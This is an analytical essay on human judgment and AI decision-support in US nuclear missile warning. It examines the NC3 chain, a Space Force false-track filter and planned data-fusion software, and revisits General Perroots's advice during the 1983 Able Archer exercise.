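# Human judgment as a check on missile warnings: what the 1983 Able Archer decision shows about AI-assisted early warning

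## How does a missile warning reach the person who decides, and where does AI come in?

Nuclear warning means detecting, in time to respond, that another country has launched nuclear weapons or is preparing to launch them. The United States has done this around the clock since the early Cold War, using satellites, radars, computers, communication links and many people who decide what the signals mean. Militaries are now adding artificial intelligence to parts of this process, which has revived an old question about how much safety a human in the chain provides.

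People who trust human judgment as a check on missile warnings often point to November 1983. During a NATO exercise called Able Archer, reports came in that Soviet air units had gone on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, advised against raising Western alert levels. He was judging an incomplete intelligence report and had received no missile alert from a warning system, though retellings sometimes describe him as overruling a machine. The distinction matters because governments run two different kinds of warning, and AI enters them in different ways.

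### Two kinds of warning

"Early warning" means detecting missiles after launch. Satellites pick up the heat of the engines, and radars track the missiles in flight. "Indications and warning" means using intelligence to judge, before any launch, whether an opponent is preparing to attack.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of US nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, uses an imaginary crisis to distinguish indications and warning from early warning. Diplomacy between NATO and Russia has collapsed, and intruders are probing NATO's networks. According to intelligence reports, Russia is dispersing its mobile missiles and moving aircraft forward. Nobody has fired anything. These signs belong to indications and warning, which can build up over weeks or months. Early warning begins when a missile leaves the ground, and in an intercontinental attack it is over within about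 half an hour.

The two also go wrong in different ways. An early-warning error is usually about a physical fact, such as when a sensor detects a missile that isn't there. In indications and warning, analysts can have every fact right and still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, they may be right that another country's aircraft are on alert but miss that the country put them there because it fears being attacked. Better sensors help less than one might hope, because no sensor measures intention.

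Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the Pentagon's term for the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists its five official functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and maintaining them. Situation monitoring, which covers warning, groups together sensor data, commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources. NC3 has more than 250 separate components, which military services and agencies added piece by piece over decades without designing them as a single system.

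### From a heat signature to a launch order

The warning process for a missile already in flight starts when satellites detect its infrared light. The main American satellites that do this are part of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), monitors for launches worldwide from geosynchronous and highly elliptical orbits. They detect a launch within minutes of liftoff, while the engines are still burning. Software on the ground turns the readings into tracks, each representing a possible moving object. Operators in Space Force warning squadrons then examine the tracks and decide which are real.

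Sodders (2023), in the Space Force article *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and that about 1,200 are false for every real one. If both figures describe the same data, that leaves five or six real launches a month, which would include other countries' tests. Sodders calls the rest false alarms, but "false tracks" is a safer term, because a false track becomes a false alarm only if people pass it up the chain as an attack.

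Next, as the missile coasts through the middle of its flight, ground-based radars track it automatically. Cortino and Murphy place these radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. The radars show where the missile is heading and provide independent confirmation, a check against a second source that does not share the first one's causes of error. The American name for this rule is dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service explains as two information sources "using different physical principles", such as radar and infrared. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might fool an infrared sensor, but it should not affect a radar.

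The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system then collates the data from all the sensors to determine whether an attack on North America, or on American assets or allies, is under way. Its algorithms combine the data and have to separate real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and tampering by hackers. Duty officers judge the result. They can ask whether the sensors are working properly and whether the picture makes sense, and the second question requires information from outside the sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's detection as semi-automated, with people interpreting the output, and argues that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of the political and military context that AI systems may lack. Duty officers draw on indications and warning for that context, because a single missile launched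 in a calm week produces the same heat as one launched during Hays's crisis.

If the signal passes this stage, a series of conference calls begins. Hays describes a scripted, escalating sequence in which participants assess the warning data in early sessions, coordinate the response in a missile attack conference as the evidence gets stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in a final conference. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon is the hub. The participants are the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, and, once the matter is serious enough, the president. Machines transmit the voices and data, but people do all the other work on these calls.

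The president alone decides whether to launch a nuclear strike. According to a separate brief from the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A military aide carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds prepared strike plans, and the president identifies himself with codes from a card called the "biscuit". Some analysts estimate that all this would have to happen in under ten minutes.

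The Pentagon and STRATCOM then turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code, and transmit it at once by radio, by satellite and through aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines. These steps are largely technical, but crews must still carry out the order. They have little room for judgment. According to the service's brief, doubts about an order's legality would lead to consultation and changes more often than to a refusal.

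So human judgment is spread unevenly along the chain. Operators and duty officers exercise much of it early on, and one person near the end exercises a great deal but sees only what the earlier steps have let through. Software that changes the information at the first step therefore affects the president's decision, even if it has no direct part in making it.

### Launch on warning

How much a missile warning matters depends on what a government plans to do with it. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations, where an attacker could destroy them, so a government that wants to be sure of using them has to fire them before they are hit. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the first missile-warning radars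 gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice and a rudimentary ability to launch on warning. Satellites made the option more robust in the early 1970s.

The alternative is to wait. Hays distinguishes launching on unambiguous confirmation of a large attack, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack before retaliating. Hays calls the second option "launch under attack", but the Congressional Research Service uses that term for a prompt launch before most of the warheads arrive. American plans include elements of all three options, and the government deliberately does not say which it would choose. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that nothing obliges a president to launch on warning, and that the Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that US forces could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. The missiles are nevertheless kept ready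 to launch within minutes.

Critics have attacked this posture for decades. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the most persistent was Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who warned that a failure in the warning system could lead to an accidental launch. Defenders answer that a president can always choose to wait, that no president would read ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack, and that having the prompt option strengthens deterrence. Their case depends mostly on the second claim, which is about human judgment. It assumes that the people in the chain will recognise ambiguous data as ambiguous, and that the data will still look ambiguous when it reaches the president.

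If a country is prepared to ride out an attack, a false alarm means a terrible half hour. Under a policy of launch on warning, the people checking the signal may be the only safeguard against a software fault starting a nuclear war.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of it

Debates about AI and weapons use terms borrowed from engineering to describe how much control a person has over a system. With a human "in the loop," the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human "on the loop," the system acts by itself, and a person can only intervene to stop it. With the human "out of the loop," the system acts by itself and nobody can intervene.

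Most proposals for using AI in nuclear launch decisions concern decision-support systems, which sort data or recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. Hardly anyone proposes removing people from these decisions, and US policy rules it out. But it is harder to say whether the person still adds anything, because people who work with such software make two opposite mistakes.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when a warning officer reports a nonexistent missile because the software scored it at 97 percent. An officer makes an omission error if he misses a real missile because the software raised no alert and he had stopped looking for himself. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when its accuracy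 warrants following it. For example, an officer embarrassed by one false alarm might dismiss the next warning from a system that is nearly always right.

All of these definitions depend on how accurate the machine is, but an outside observer can't tell a wise override from a foolish one. A good record of overrides is also weak evidence of good judgment by itself. By the Space Force's figures, an operator who dismissed every track without looking would be right about 1,200 times in 1,201 but would miss every launch.

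### What AI does in this chain in 2026

Much of the automation in missile warning is ordinary software that is easy to mistake for AI. The largest recent change is a ground system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), which processes data from the warning satellites. Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that runs the satellites, announced that a warning squadron in Colorado had accepted FORGE's data processing for operations on September 23, 2025. Sodders describes FORGE at length in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* without mentioning AI. Dumbacher similarly judges that most upgrades in the wider modernisation replace analog equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning, with likely exceptions in nuclear planning, in combining intelligence data and in early warning.

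The best-documented use of machine learning in early warning is a filter for false tracks. It won an internal Space Force competition in 2022 and received a total budget of $5.4 million, compared with the $3.5 billion in discretionary funds that the Pentagon requested for space-based missile warning and tracking in fiscal 2026. It compares dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, with logs of past events. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter cut the false ones by 80 percent and discarded no real event. At that rate, operators would face about 240 false tracks for each real one instead of 1,200.

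It is encouraging that the filter discarded no real events, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real. If the test data had the same mix as daily operations, about 83 of them were, and a filter with a true miss rate of three or four percent could still process 83 real tracks without missing any. The filter also learned from past launches, so it could sort a new kind of missile wrongly, which is the mistake an operator would least want it to make. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company building the filter, told the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET that the developers have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear.

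It is also not entirely clear what the filter does with a track it rates as false. Sodders writes that the aim is to reduce the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that operators never see them. Stengel describes software that marks the track as doubtful but still shows it to the operator, who makes the decision. Both versions would count as keeping a human in the loop. In Stengel's version, the operator can still catch a mistake, provided automation bias has not weakened the habit of checking. If the software hides the track, an attack wrongly rated as false would go unnoticed until a radar detected it.

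The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by early 2025, but no clear public evidence shows that it did. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes it as software that Northrop was developing in 2024 and qualifies its benefits with "if successful". The filter is therefore best treated as planned until better evidence appears.

Data fusion, the combining of many sources into one picture, is also mostly a plan. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was taking bids for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. Its notice describes software that would merge radar and other sensor feeds, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, and display the result within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. The software would give each alert a confidence score and show its reasoning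 and the origin of the data. The alerts should suit "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", so the notice doesn't specify what role, if any, a person would play.

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a tool for missile defence, where operators must decide quickly which targets to use scarce interceptors on. Nothing in the project description links it to nuclear launch. However, the project mixes the two kinds of warning more thoroughly than any other proposal here, because one program would take in both radar returns and intelligence reports and look for "predictive threat behaviors" as well as objects in flight. This may well produce better alerts, but it could also weaken independent confirmation. An intelligence report that an attack is likely might raise the score of a doubtful radar track, and an officer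 who then saw both would mistake them for two separate pieces of evidence.

By early 2027, FORGE is due to support the squadron that runs the round-the-clock national warning mission, and it is later due to take in data from ground radars. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. The Pentagon's strategy for linking all its command networks puts AI at the stage it calls "make sense", between sensing and acting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into it. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* reports that the Air Force also wants an AI interface for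 the maintenance records of its Minuteman III missiles, though this is outside the warning chain.

Certification probably explains some of the slowness. SBIRS had to pass a formal process meant to show that it performs exactly as intended even under attack, and Hays doubts that anyone yet knows how to certify AI tools that fuse data or support decisions. Hays also sees an emerging way for AI to bypass certification. The military is rapidly launching satellites that lack nuclear certification but may still supply data for nuclear warning, and AI could come in with that data.

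Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are for now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Work on nuclear uses continues, and their example of progress is the cybersecurity of NC3, where AI helps protect the networks but does not interpret warnings. Much of the nuclear work is secret, so outsiders could be missing something, but the modest budget of the false-track filter and the absence of AI from the published account of FORGE both fit their view.

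Intelligence analysis deserves the most attention of the uses on that list, because AI is already used for it and because indications and warning depend on it. Scharre and Depp report that the US military relied on AI for analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) argues that AI is increasingly entering the systems that predict launches before they happen, as part of a doctrine known as "left of launch", which aims to stop missiles on the ground by sabotage, cyberattack or pre-emptive strike. The article's tone is openly alarmed, and its evidence concerns where the technology is heading more than what is in service. Still, an officer in Perroots's job today would be more likely to encounter AI in an intelligence summary than in a missile alarm.

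## What did General Perroots know in November 1983, and what did he advise?

Nearly everything known about the decision comes from Perroots. In January 1989, as he retired from his last post as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), he wrote a memorandum on what he remembered of Able Archer and sent it to the director of central intelligence, among others. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* (2021) contains the text with a few passages censored. According to Kaplan's Slate article *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), the DIA told lawyers seeking the memorandum that it had lost the document, but State Department historians found a copy in a CIA file.

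The account deserves some caution because the conversation was private and was written down five years later. But Perroots had little reason to invent it in this form, because it portrays him as lacking the most important facts.

In November 1983 Perroots was a brigadier general or a major general, not yet the lieutenant general that Kaplan and others call him. His official U.S. Air Force biography, *Lieutenant General Leonard H. Perroots*, dates that promotion to October 1, 1985. The CIA's *Appointment of MGEN Leonard H. Perroots* (1985) lists him as a brigadier general from August 1981 and a major general by February 1985. When the exercise took place, he had been working mostly in air force intelligence since 1955, including a tour in Vietnam, and had been at the European headquarters in Ramstein, West Germany, for three years.

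### The report he read on November 5

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Perroots remembered it as routine, with a scenario that planners had deliberately kept uncontroversial, and he recalled no unusual tension in Europe. He found it a little strange that Soviet units that intercepted NATO's radio signals had not gone back to barracks after Autumn Forge, the larger series of exercises to which Able Archer belonged. This did not worry him much, because the Soviets had long listened in on practice launch messages.

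On the evening of November 4, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, issued a report about the Soviet air force in East Germany. Perroots read it the next morning and discussed it with his air analysts. As of the evening of November 2, the fighter-bomber divisions there had been on heightened alert, with extra staff in their command posts around the clock. Each regiment also had orders to arm one squadron and hold it at 30 minutes' readiness to "destroy first-line enemy targets". Perroots calculated that this would put at least 108 fighter-bombers on alert if the order applied equally to every regiment, but nobody had counted the armed aircraft.

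The news was also old, because the NSA issued its report 50 hours after the time it described and Perroots did not see it until the following morning. Aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness could have attacked long before he knew that they were armed. The fact that they had not was weak evidence against an imminent attack, though he does not mention this reasoning.

A request from a squadron at Neuruppin in East Germany was more worrying. The alert aircraft were supposed to carry a pod that jams enemy radar, but the squadron asked to leave it off because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, and apparently got permission. Perroots's analysts reasoned that a squadron would already know how its usual practice load affected the aircraft. If the problem came as a surprise, the crews were probably loading weapons they had never carried before, which suggested a real wartime load.

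The inference was clever, but it did not establish what the weapons were. It is also unclear when Perroots had it. He attributes the Neuruppin detail to "subsequent NSA reporting", so it arrived after the first report, but he does not date his conversation with his commander. He describes the pod before he describes the conversation, so he may have known about it by then, but the State Department text does not make this clear.

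### Minter's question

Perroots told General Billy Minter, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe, that there was some unusual activity in East Germany, which was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should increase "the real force generation", meaning the arming, fuelling and crewing of aircraft so that they are ready for war. He said "real" because American units were already simulating this. In the exercise they were at a simulated NATO alert level called State Orange, and several bases, including Ramstein, were running tests in which crews simulated preparing combat aircraft.

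Perroots answered that they would watch the situation carefully, but that there was not enough evidence to raise the real alert level. He records nothing else of the exchange. Minter had discretionary authority to raise the alert and did not use it, so the decision was formally his and Perroots's role was advisory.

The advice combined a guess about why the Soviets were active with a judgment about how much evidence would justify a response. Either could have been wrong even if the other was right. An American alert might have frightened the Soviets into going further if they were only reacting to the exercise. But if they were preparing to attack, waiting for more evidence would have left NATO's aircraft exposed on their bases.

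Sources disagree about when the exercise began. Perroots says it started on the morning of November 3. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, gives November 7 to 11. The sources agree more closely about the end. According to Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), NATO's after-action report puts the last simulated nuclear strikes on the morning of November 11. The Board mentions messages before the exercise that moved forces, on paper, from normal readiness through several alert levels. Perroots may have counted these as the start.

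The dates matter because Perroots told Minter that the Soviets were reacting to an "ongoing" exercise. By the Board's dates, the main exercise had not begun when he read the NSA report. Even by his own dates, the Soviet alert started the evening before the exercise did. The Board found that the Soviets expected the exercise between November 3 and 11, so they could have been reacting to it in advance. But Perroots could not have inferred the cause from the order of events, and was relying on what he knew of Soviet habits.

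### The alert that the warning system missed

A second NSA report, on the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland, arrived on December 2, three weeks after the exercise. Marshal Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet air forces, had ordered all the army's units on alert at the same time as those in East Germany. The alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots writes that the two reports together gave "a much more ominous picture".

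Part of the delay came from the source, which could not supply the material in near real time. Distribution also slowed the report, because it carried the codeword GAMMA, used for especially sensitive intercepts, and the Tactical Fusion Center at Boerfink in West Germany did not receive GAMMA reports electronically. Perroots fixed this afterwards.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later reported that Soviet helicopters had moved nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. Kaplan reports that crews loaded nuclear bombs onto several aircraft. Perroots does not say this in the memorandum, where he mentions only the suspected war load at Neuruppin and the nuclear "preparations" in Poland.

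American intelligence also missed a halt in Soviet training flights, which it could have detected without a secret source. The air units had stopped flying, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Such a halt should be easy to notice, but each quiet day had an innocent explanation. According to Perroots, the alert began after dark on a Wednesday, and two days without flying led into a weekend. The following Monday, November 7, was a public holiday marking the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Perroots later suggested moving the exercise away from the holiday because he thought the overlap created a warning problem "that can never be solved".

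Around November 9, overhead photographs showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on air-defence alert at a base in East Germany, and the warning system finally raised a single indicator. By then the flights had been suspended for a week according to Perroots, or five days according to the Board. The Soviet alert was over by November 11. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, add that no President's Daily Brief mentioned the exercise or the Soviet response at the time.

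Perroots wrote that the indications and warning system never reflected the alert, a slight overstatement given the late indicator. The CIA and the National Warning Staff, an office that watched for signs of war, disagreed. In their reply to him, which appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), they wrote that the Defense Department's system had shown Soviet air units in both Poland and East Germany at a high state of alert, and that Perroots had given his advice "despite the evidence of his own warning system".

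Perroots's version is more believable. The Advisory Board examined hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 officials, and it also concluded that the alert had "sounded no alarm bells" in the system. The mention of Poland is suspicious because the NSA report on the units there came out only in December. The writers of the reply may have confused what officers saw in November with what they learned later. The Board caught them in another error of chronology: they had explained a 1984 judgment partly by a death in 1985. However, censors have removed several lines from the reply that might make it easier to reconcile with Perroots's account.

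Missing data contributed to the failure, and so did an assumption analysts made about it, which the Board calls "potentially dangerous" in a footnote. When analysts had no information about a unit's readiness, they assumed it was normal. They then treated the lack of reports about Poland as evidence that the Soviets could not be seriously worried, reasoning that otherwise more units would have been on alert.

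Perroots did not find his own part in this reassuring. He wrote about what he would have told Minter if he had had both reports: "I am uncertain what advice I would have given."

### Good judgment or good luck?

The Board thought that Perroots gave the right advice without enough information. Its report describes his recommendation as "made in ignorance" and as "fortuitous, if ill-informed". This criticism applies more to Washington than to Perroots. The officers involved had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking about a surprise attack might have changed.

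Kaplan gives a different account, in which Minter was about to answer the Soviet moves with similar ones, as American commanders ordinarily did. Perroots persuaded him to hold off because he had seen that this exercise was unlike earlier ones, read the Soviet moves correctly, and realised that a response could worsen the situation or even trigger a war.

Kaplan is right that Perroots told Minter the Soviets were probably reacting to Able Archer, and the NSA later reached the same conclusion. Perroots was an experienced intelligence officer who consulted his analysts, offered an explanation and said that the evidence fell short. He was not simply guessing, and "instinct" is an ungenerous word for his judgment.

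But the rest of Kaplan's version goes beyond the memorandum. In the memorandum, Minter asked a question, and Perroots does not describe him as about to act. Perroots gave a lack of evidence as his reason for waiting. He did not tell Minter that an American alert might provoke the Soviets, and he raised that possibility only in 1989, with five years' more information. He also did not see that this exercise was different. He remembered it as benign and wrote that it was "difficult for all of us to grasp" how it might have looked from Moscow.

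He therefore understood the cause of the Soviet activity but not its scale or seriousness. According to the CIA reply, Perroots believed he had made "a correct judgment but for the wrong reasons".

Some historians and former officials doubt that there was much danger. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) argues that the officials who discounted Soviet fears, "even Perroots at the time", were right. If so, his advice was sound rather than lucky, because a calm reading of the first report was accurate. That depends on whether Moscow really feared an attack, which is a separate dispute.

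Perroots may have been lucky, however frightened the Soviets were. If they had been preparing to attack, the first NSA report would still have described much the same thing, armed squadrons at 30 minutes' readiness, and the flying would have stopped over the same holiday. The report from Poland would still have come too late. Perroots would presumably have found the evidence insufficient, advised Minter to wait, and missed the attack. His advice turned out to be right, but because his evidence would have looked the same either way, the outcome is weak evidence that he could tell whether an attack was coming.

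### Was it a human override?

Perroots did not override a machine at Ramstein, in the ordinary sense of rejecting what it reports or stopping what it is about to do. No satellite or radar reported missiles, and no computer recommended an alert. The NSA report described intercepted communications, and people had chosen what to put in it. Perroots accepted the report as true. If he disagreed with anything, it was the idea that the report called for a response.

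Perroots advised leaving things as they were, which was already the default. Nobody had ordered a real American alert, and none was under way for him to call off. His position was therefore very different from that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who about six weeks earlier had judged a satellite alarm of incoming missiles to be false.

The closest support for the override story is the CIA reply's claim that Perroots acted despite his own warning system. Even if that were accurate, the "system" was largely a set of indicators that analysts watched and updated from intelligence reports. Using such a system includes weighing an indicator and deciding that it falls short.

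Later descriptions have nevertheless made the episode sound more dramatic. Jones and colleagues put it under a headline in which an alert general acts "to Stop Escalation of the Crisis". The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), which announced the release of the memorandum, states that Perroots "oversaw" the exercise and decided not to escalate. "Decided not to escalate" is a fair summary of the effect, but it suggests he knew that escalation was close, when he thought he was looking at an odd Soviet response to a dull exercise.

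He also had time to wait for another report, look at photographs and talk to his analysts again, because the aircraft stood on alert for about nine days. An officer facing a missile alarm has only minutes to respond, so he mostly can't use the skill Perroots showed in holding off until the evidence improved.

### If software had joined the two reports

It is natural to ask what the data-fusion software that the Pentagon now wants would have done for Perroots.

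Software alone could not have given Minter and Perroots a more accurate picture on November 5, because the material on the 4th Air Army did not yet exist in usable form. If the source had also been faster and Ramstein had been allowed to see GAMMA material, they would have had a single picture of Soviet air units in two countries, on alert under orders from the head of the air forces, with flying suspended and preparations for immediate nuclear use. That would have been more accurate than what they had, but also much more frightening.

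There is a good case that the merged picture would have made escalation more likely. Perroots said he waited because he had insufficient evidence, and the merged picture would have removed much of that reason. Minter was already asking about a real alert based on the first report. Perroots, who knew both men's thinking better than anyone, would not promise that his advice would have been the same. According to the reply in the State Department note, he worried that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert even with better intelligence, and that this "could have serious escalatory consequences".

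The timing would have made an alert especially dangerous. American crews were already simulating preparations for war, so Soviet observers would have seen an exercise turn into a real mobilisation. Perroots later learned from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected to Britain, that analysts in Moscow expected the West to attack from State Orange, the alert level NATO was simulating.

The merged picture would have shown the aircraft accurately but not why the Soviets were arming them. The Soviets had tried to keep much of their alert secret. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought this secrecy could mean either that they were preparing a surprise attack or that they wanted to be able to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared. In either case, they would have armed aircraft, made nuclear preparations and kept quiet about it.

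To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after the first report an officer gives a 90 percent chance that the alert is routine, a 9 percent chance that the Soviets are afraid of being attacked, and a 1 percent chance that they are about to attack. A second report is ten times as likely under either of the last two explanations as under the first. The chance of an attack rises to about 5 percent, and the chance that the Soviets are afraid rises to about 47 percent. Fear is still nine times as likely as aggression. But an officer who sees the risk of nuclear attack rise fivefold may well feel that he has to do something, and raising the alert is the worst response if the Soviets are afraid, which is the explanation whose probability has risen most.

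A confidence score could make this worse. The software might correctly report a 97 percent probability that the 4th Air Army was preparing nuclear weapons, and a tired officer could misread that as a 97 percent chance of war.

A fuller picture would also have included reassuring facts. The CIA reply noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone on a similar alert, and the Board acknowledged that American intelligence found no sign of the large-scale mobilisation that most analysts expected before an attack on NATO. Good software would have shown this next to the alarming reports. Much would have depended on how it handled missing data. If it had recorded units with no data as normal, it would have repeated the analysts' mistake faster. Marking them as unknown would have been more accurate but less reassuring.

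More information could also have given Minter better options than the two he asked about, raising the alert or leaving it alone. If he had known how seriously the Soviets were taking the exercise, he could have suspended the tests at his own bases or asked his superiors whether to tone down Able Archer itself. Perroots mentions neither option, presumably because people who think an exercise is harmless don't look for ways to make it less threatening.

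The strongest argument for the software is that a government cannot plan to be uninformed only when the information is misleading. Ignorance favoured restraint in 1983, and restraint happened to be right, but the same gaps in information would have hidden a real attack.

The merged picture would probably have made a real American alert more likely. Minter was inclined to ask about one, the evidence would have been stronger, and neither man had any guidance that the Soviets might be afraid. With that guidance, the same data could have made them less inclined to raise the alert. The Board recommended similar guidance for the most important intelligence estimates, which would set out each plausible explanation with a rough probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. Minter would then have seen the danger of frightening the Soviets on the same page as the danger of being caught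 unprepared. He would still have faced a hard choice, since the consequences of either mistake would have been enormous.

The CIA reply proposed the simpler remedy of having Washington send theatre commanders its assessments of Soviet intentions in time to use them. But the first national assessment on the question came out in May 1984, and it dismissed the Soviet response to Able Archer as a counter-exercise by a government that did not really fear an attack. The Board thought this conclusion was wrong. If Perroots had received that assessment in November, it would have supported his advice to wait, but the reasons behind his correct advice would still have been wrong.

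## How close to war was the Able Archer exercise?

The importance of Perroots's advice depends on how the Soviet Union would have reacted to a real American alert. He may have helped prevent a nuclear war if the alert would have frightened Moscow into attacking, but if Moscow would have taken it calmly, he mostly spared some air crews the strain of an alert. Historians have argued about the danger for decades, but they have usually asked how much the exercise frightened the Soviets as it happened, without an American alert.

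### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was a command post exercise. Headquarters staff exchanged messages and made decisions as if they were at war, but hardly any troops moved. It was the last part of the Autumn Forge series of exercises, which had earlier included a real airlift of thousands of American soldiers to Europe.

The historian Simon Miles describes the exercise's scenario in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Soviet and American proxies fight in Iran, Syria and Yemen, and by the autumn Soviet troops have invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On November 4 the Soviet army enters West Germany with a chemical attack. NATO responds with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When these fail to stop the advance, NATO launches an all-out attack on the territory of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Miles dates the scenario's first use of nuclear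 weapons to November 9.

NATO held the exercise every year, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found several changes in the 1983 version. In earlier versions the imaginary forces had been at General Alert throughout. This time the messages moved them from normal readiness to General Alert in stages, so to a Soviet listener the alliance would have seemed to be preparing for war. NATO was also testing new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Although the exercise was supposed to take place on paper, the Board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

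According to Miles, the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

US-Soviet relations were very bad by the time of the exercise. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and the first American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. The Pershing II had a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but the Soviets believed it could fly 2,500 kilometres and hit command posts around the city with about eight minutes' warning.

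### Why Moscow might have been afraid

Soviet planners had long thought that a NATO attack might begin as an exercise. The Board notes that when Warsaw Pact forces practised against a surprise attack, they always imagined NATO "jumping off" from a large training manoeuvre before it was fully ready. The Soviets had themselves used exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. This history is consistent with a report Perroots later heard that analysts in Moscow expected an attack to start from State Orange, the alert level American units were simulating.

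In February 1983, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, sent its London station a directive that described NATO's "so-called nuclear consultations" as probably one of the stages of immediate preparation for an attack. Moscow thought the attack would come seven to ten days after the preliminary decision to launch it. Able Archer rehearsed those consultations, so an officer who followed the directive strictly would have had to report the exercise as a warning sign.

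The best-known witness to Soviet fear is Oleg Gordievsky, who worked at the KGB's London station while spying for Britain. He described seeing a telegram from Moscow on November 8 or 9 that wrongly reported that American bases had gone on alert. According to Gordievsky, the KGB thought the countdown to a nuclear first strike might have begun under cover of the exercise.

The Board also relied on evidence from sources other than Gordievsky. An officer in another Warsaw Pact service was trying at the time to learn about a major NATO exercise, under orders to look for signs of an American first strike. The Soviets also flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers, apparently to check whether American naval forces were moving forward. On November 11 Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, assured senior officers that "no enemy intrigues will catch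 us unawares."

British officials were worried too. In 1984, Sir Robert Armstrong, the cabinet secretary, wrote a draft minute, *Soviet Union* (released in 2013), that contrasted the Soviet response to Able Archer with an ordinary Soviet exercise. The response fell on a major holiday, did not seem to belong to the Soviet exercise programme, involved real military activity and alerts, and was limited to Central Europe, the area the NATO exercise covered. This is good evidence that the Soviets were responding to Able Archer, but it doesn't show whether they did so out of fear.

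The Board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. It thought that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or counterattack a NATO strike. But it wrote that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge", and that the mixed response might reflect uncertainty in Moscow about what the Americans were doing. Later accounts tend to quote the "hair trigger" phrase without these qualifications.

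Nate Jones, who published a collection of documents on the exercise while at the National Security Archive, goes further and argues that the Soviets were actively preparing for a surprise nuclear attack. When the State Department released Perroots's memorandum, Jones and Hoffman (2021) presented it as confirmation in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets*. They write that fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had orders to load nuclear bombs. Perroots does not say this in the memorandum, though the helicopter deliveries make it plausible.

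### Project RYaN

Much of the dispute is about Project RYaN, whose name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The Board calls it VRYAN, adding the word for "surprise". The name can mean either a worldwide search for signs of a coming attack or a computer program, and it helps to distinguish the two.

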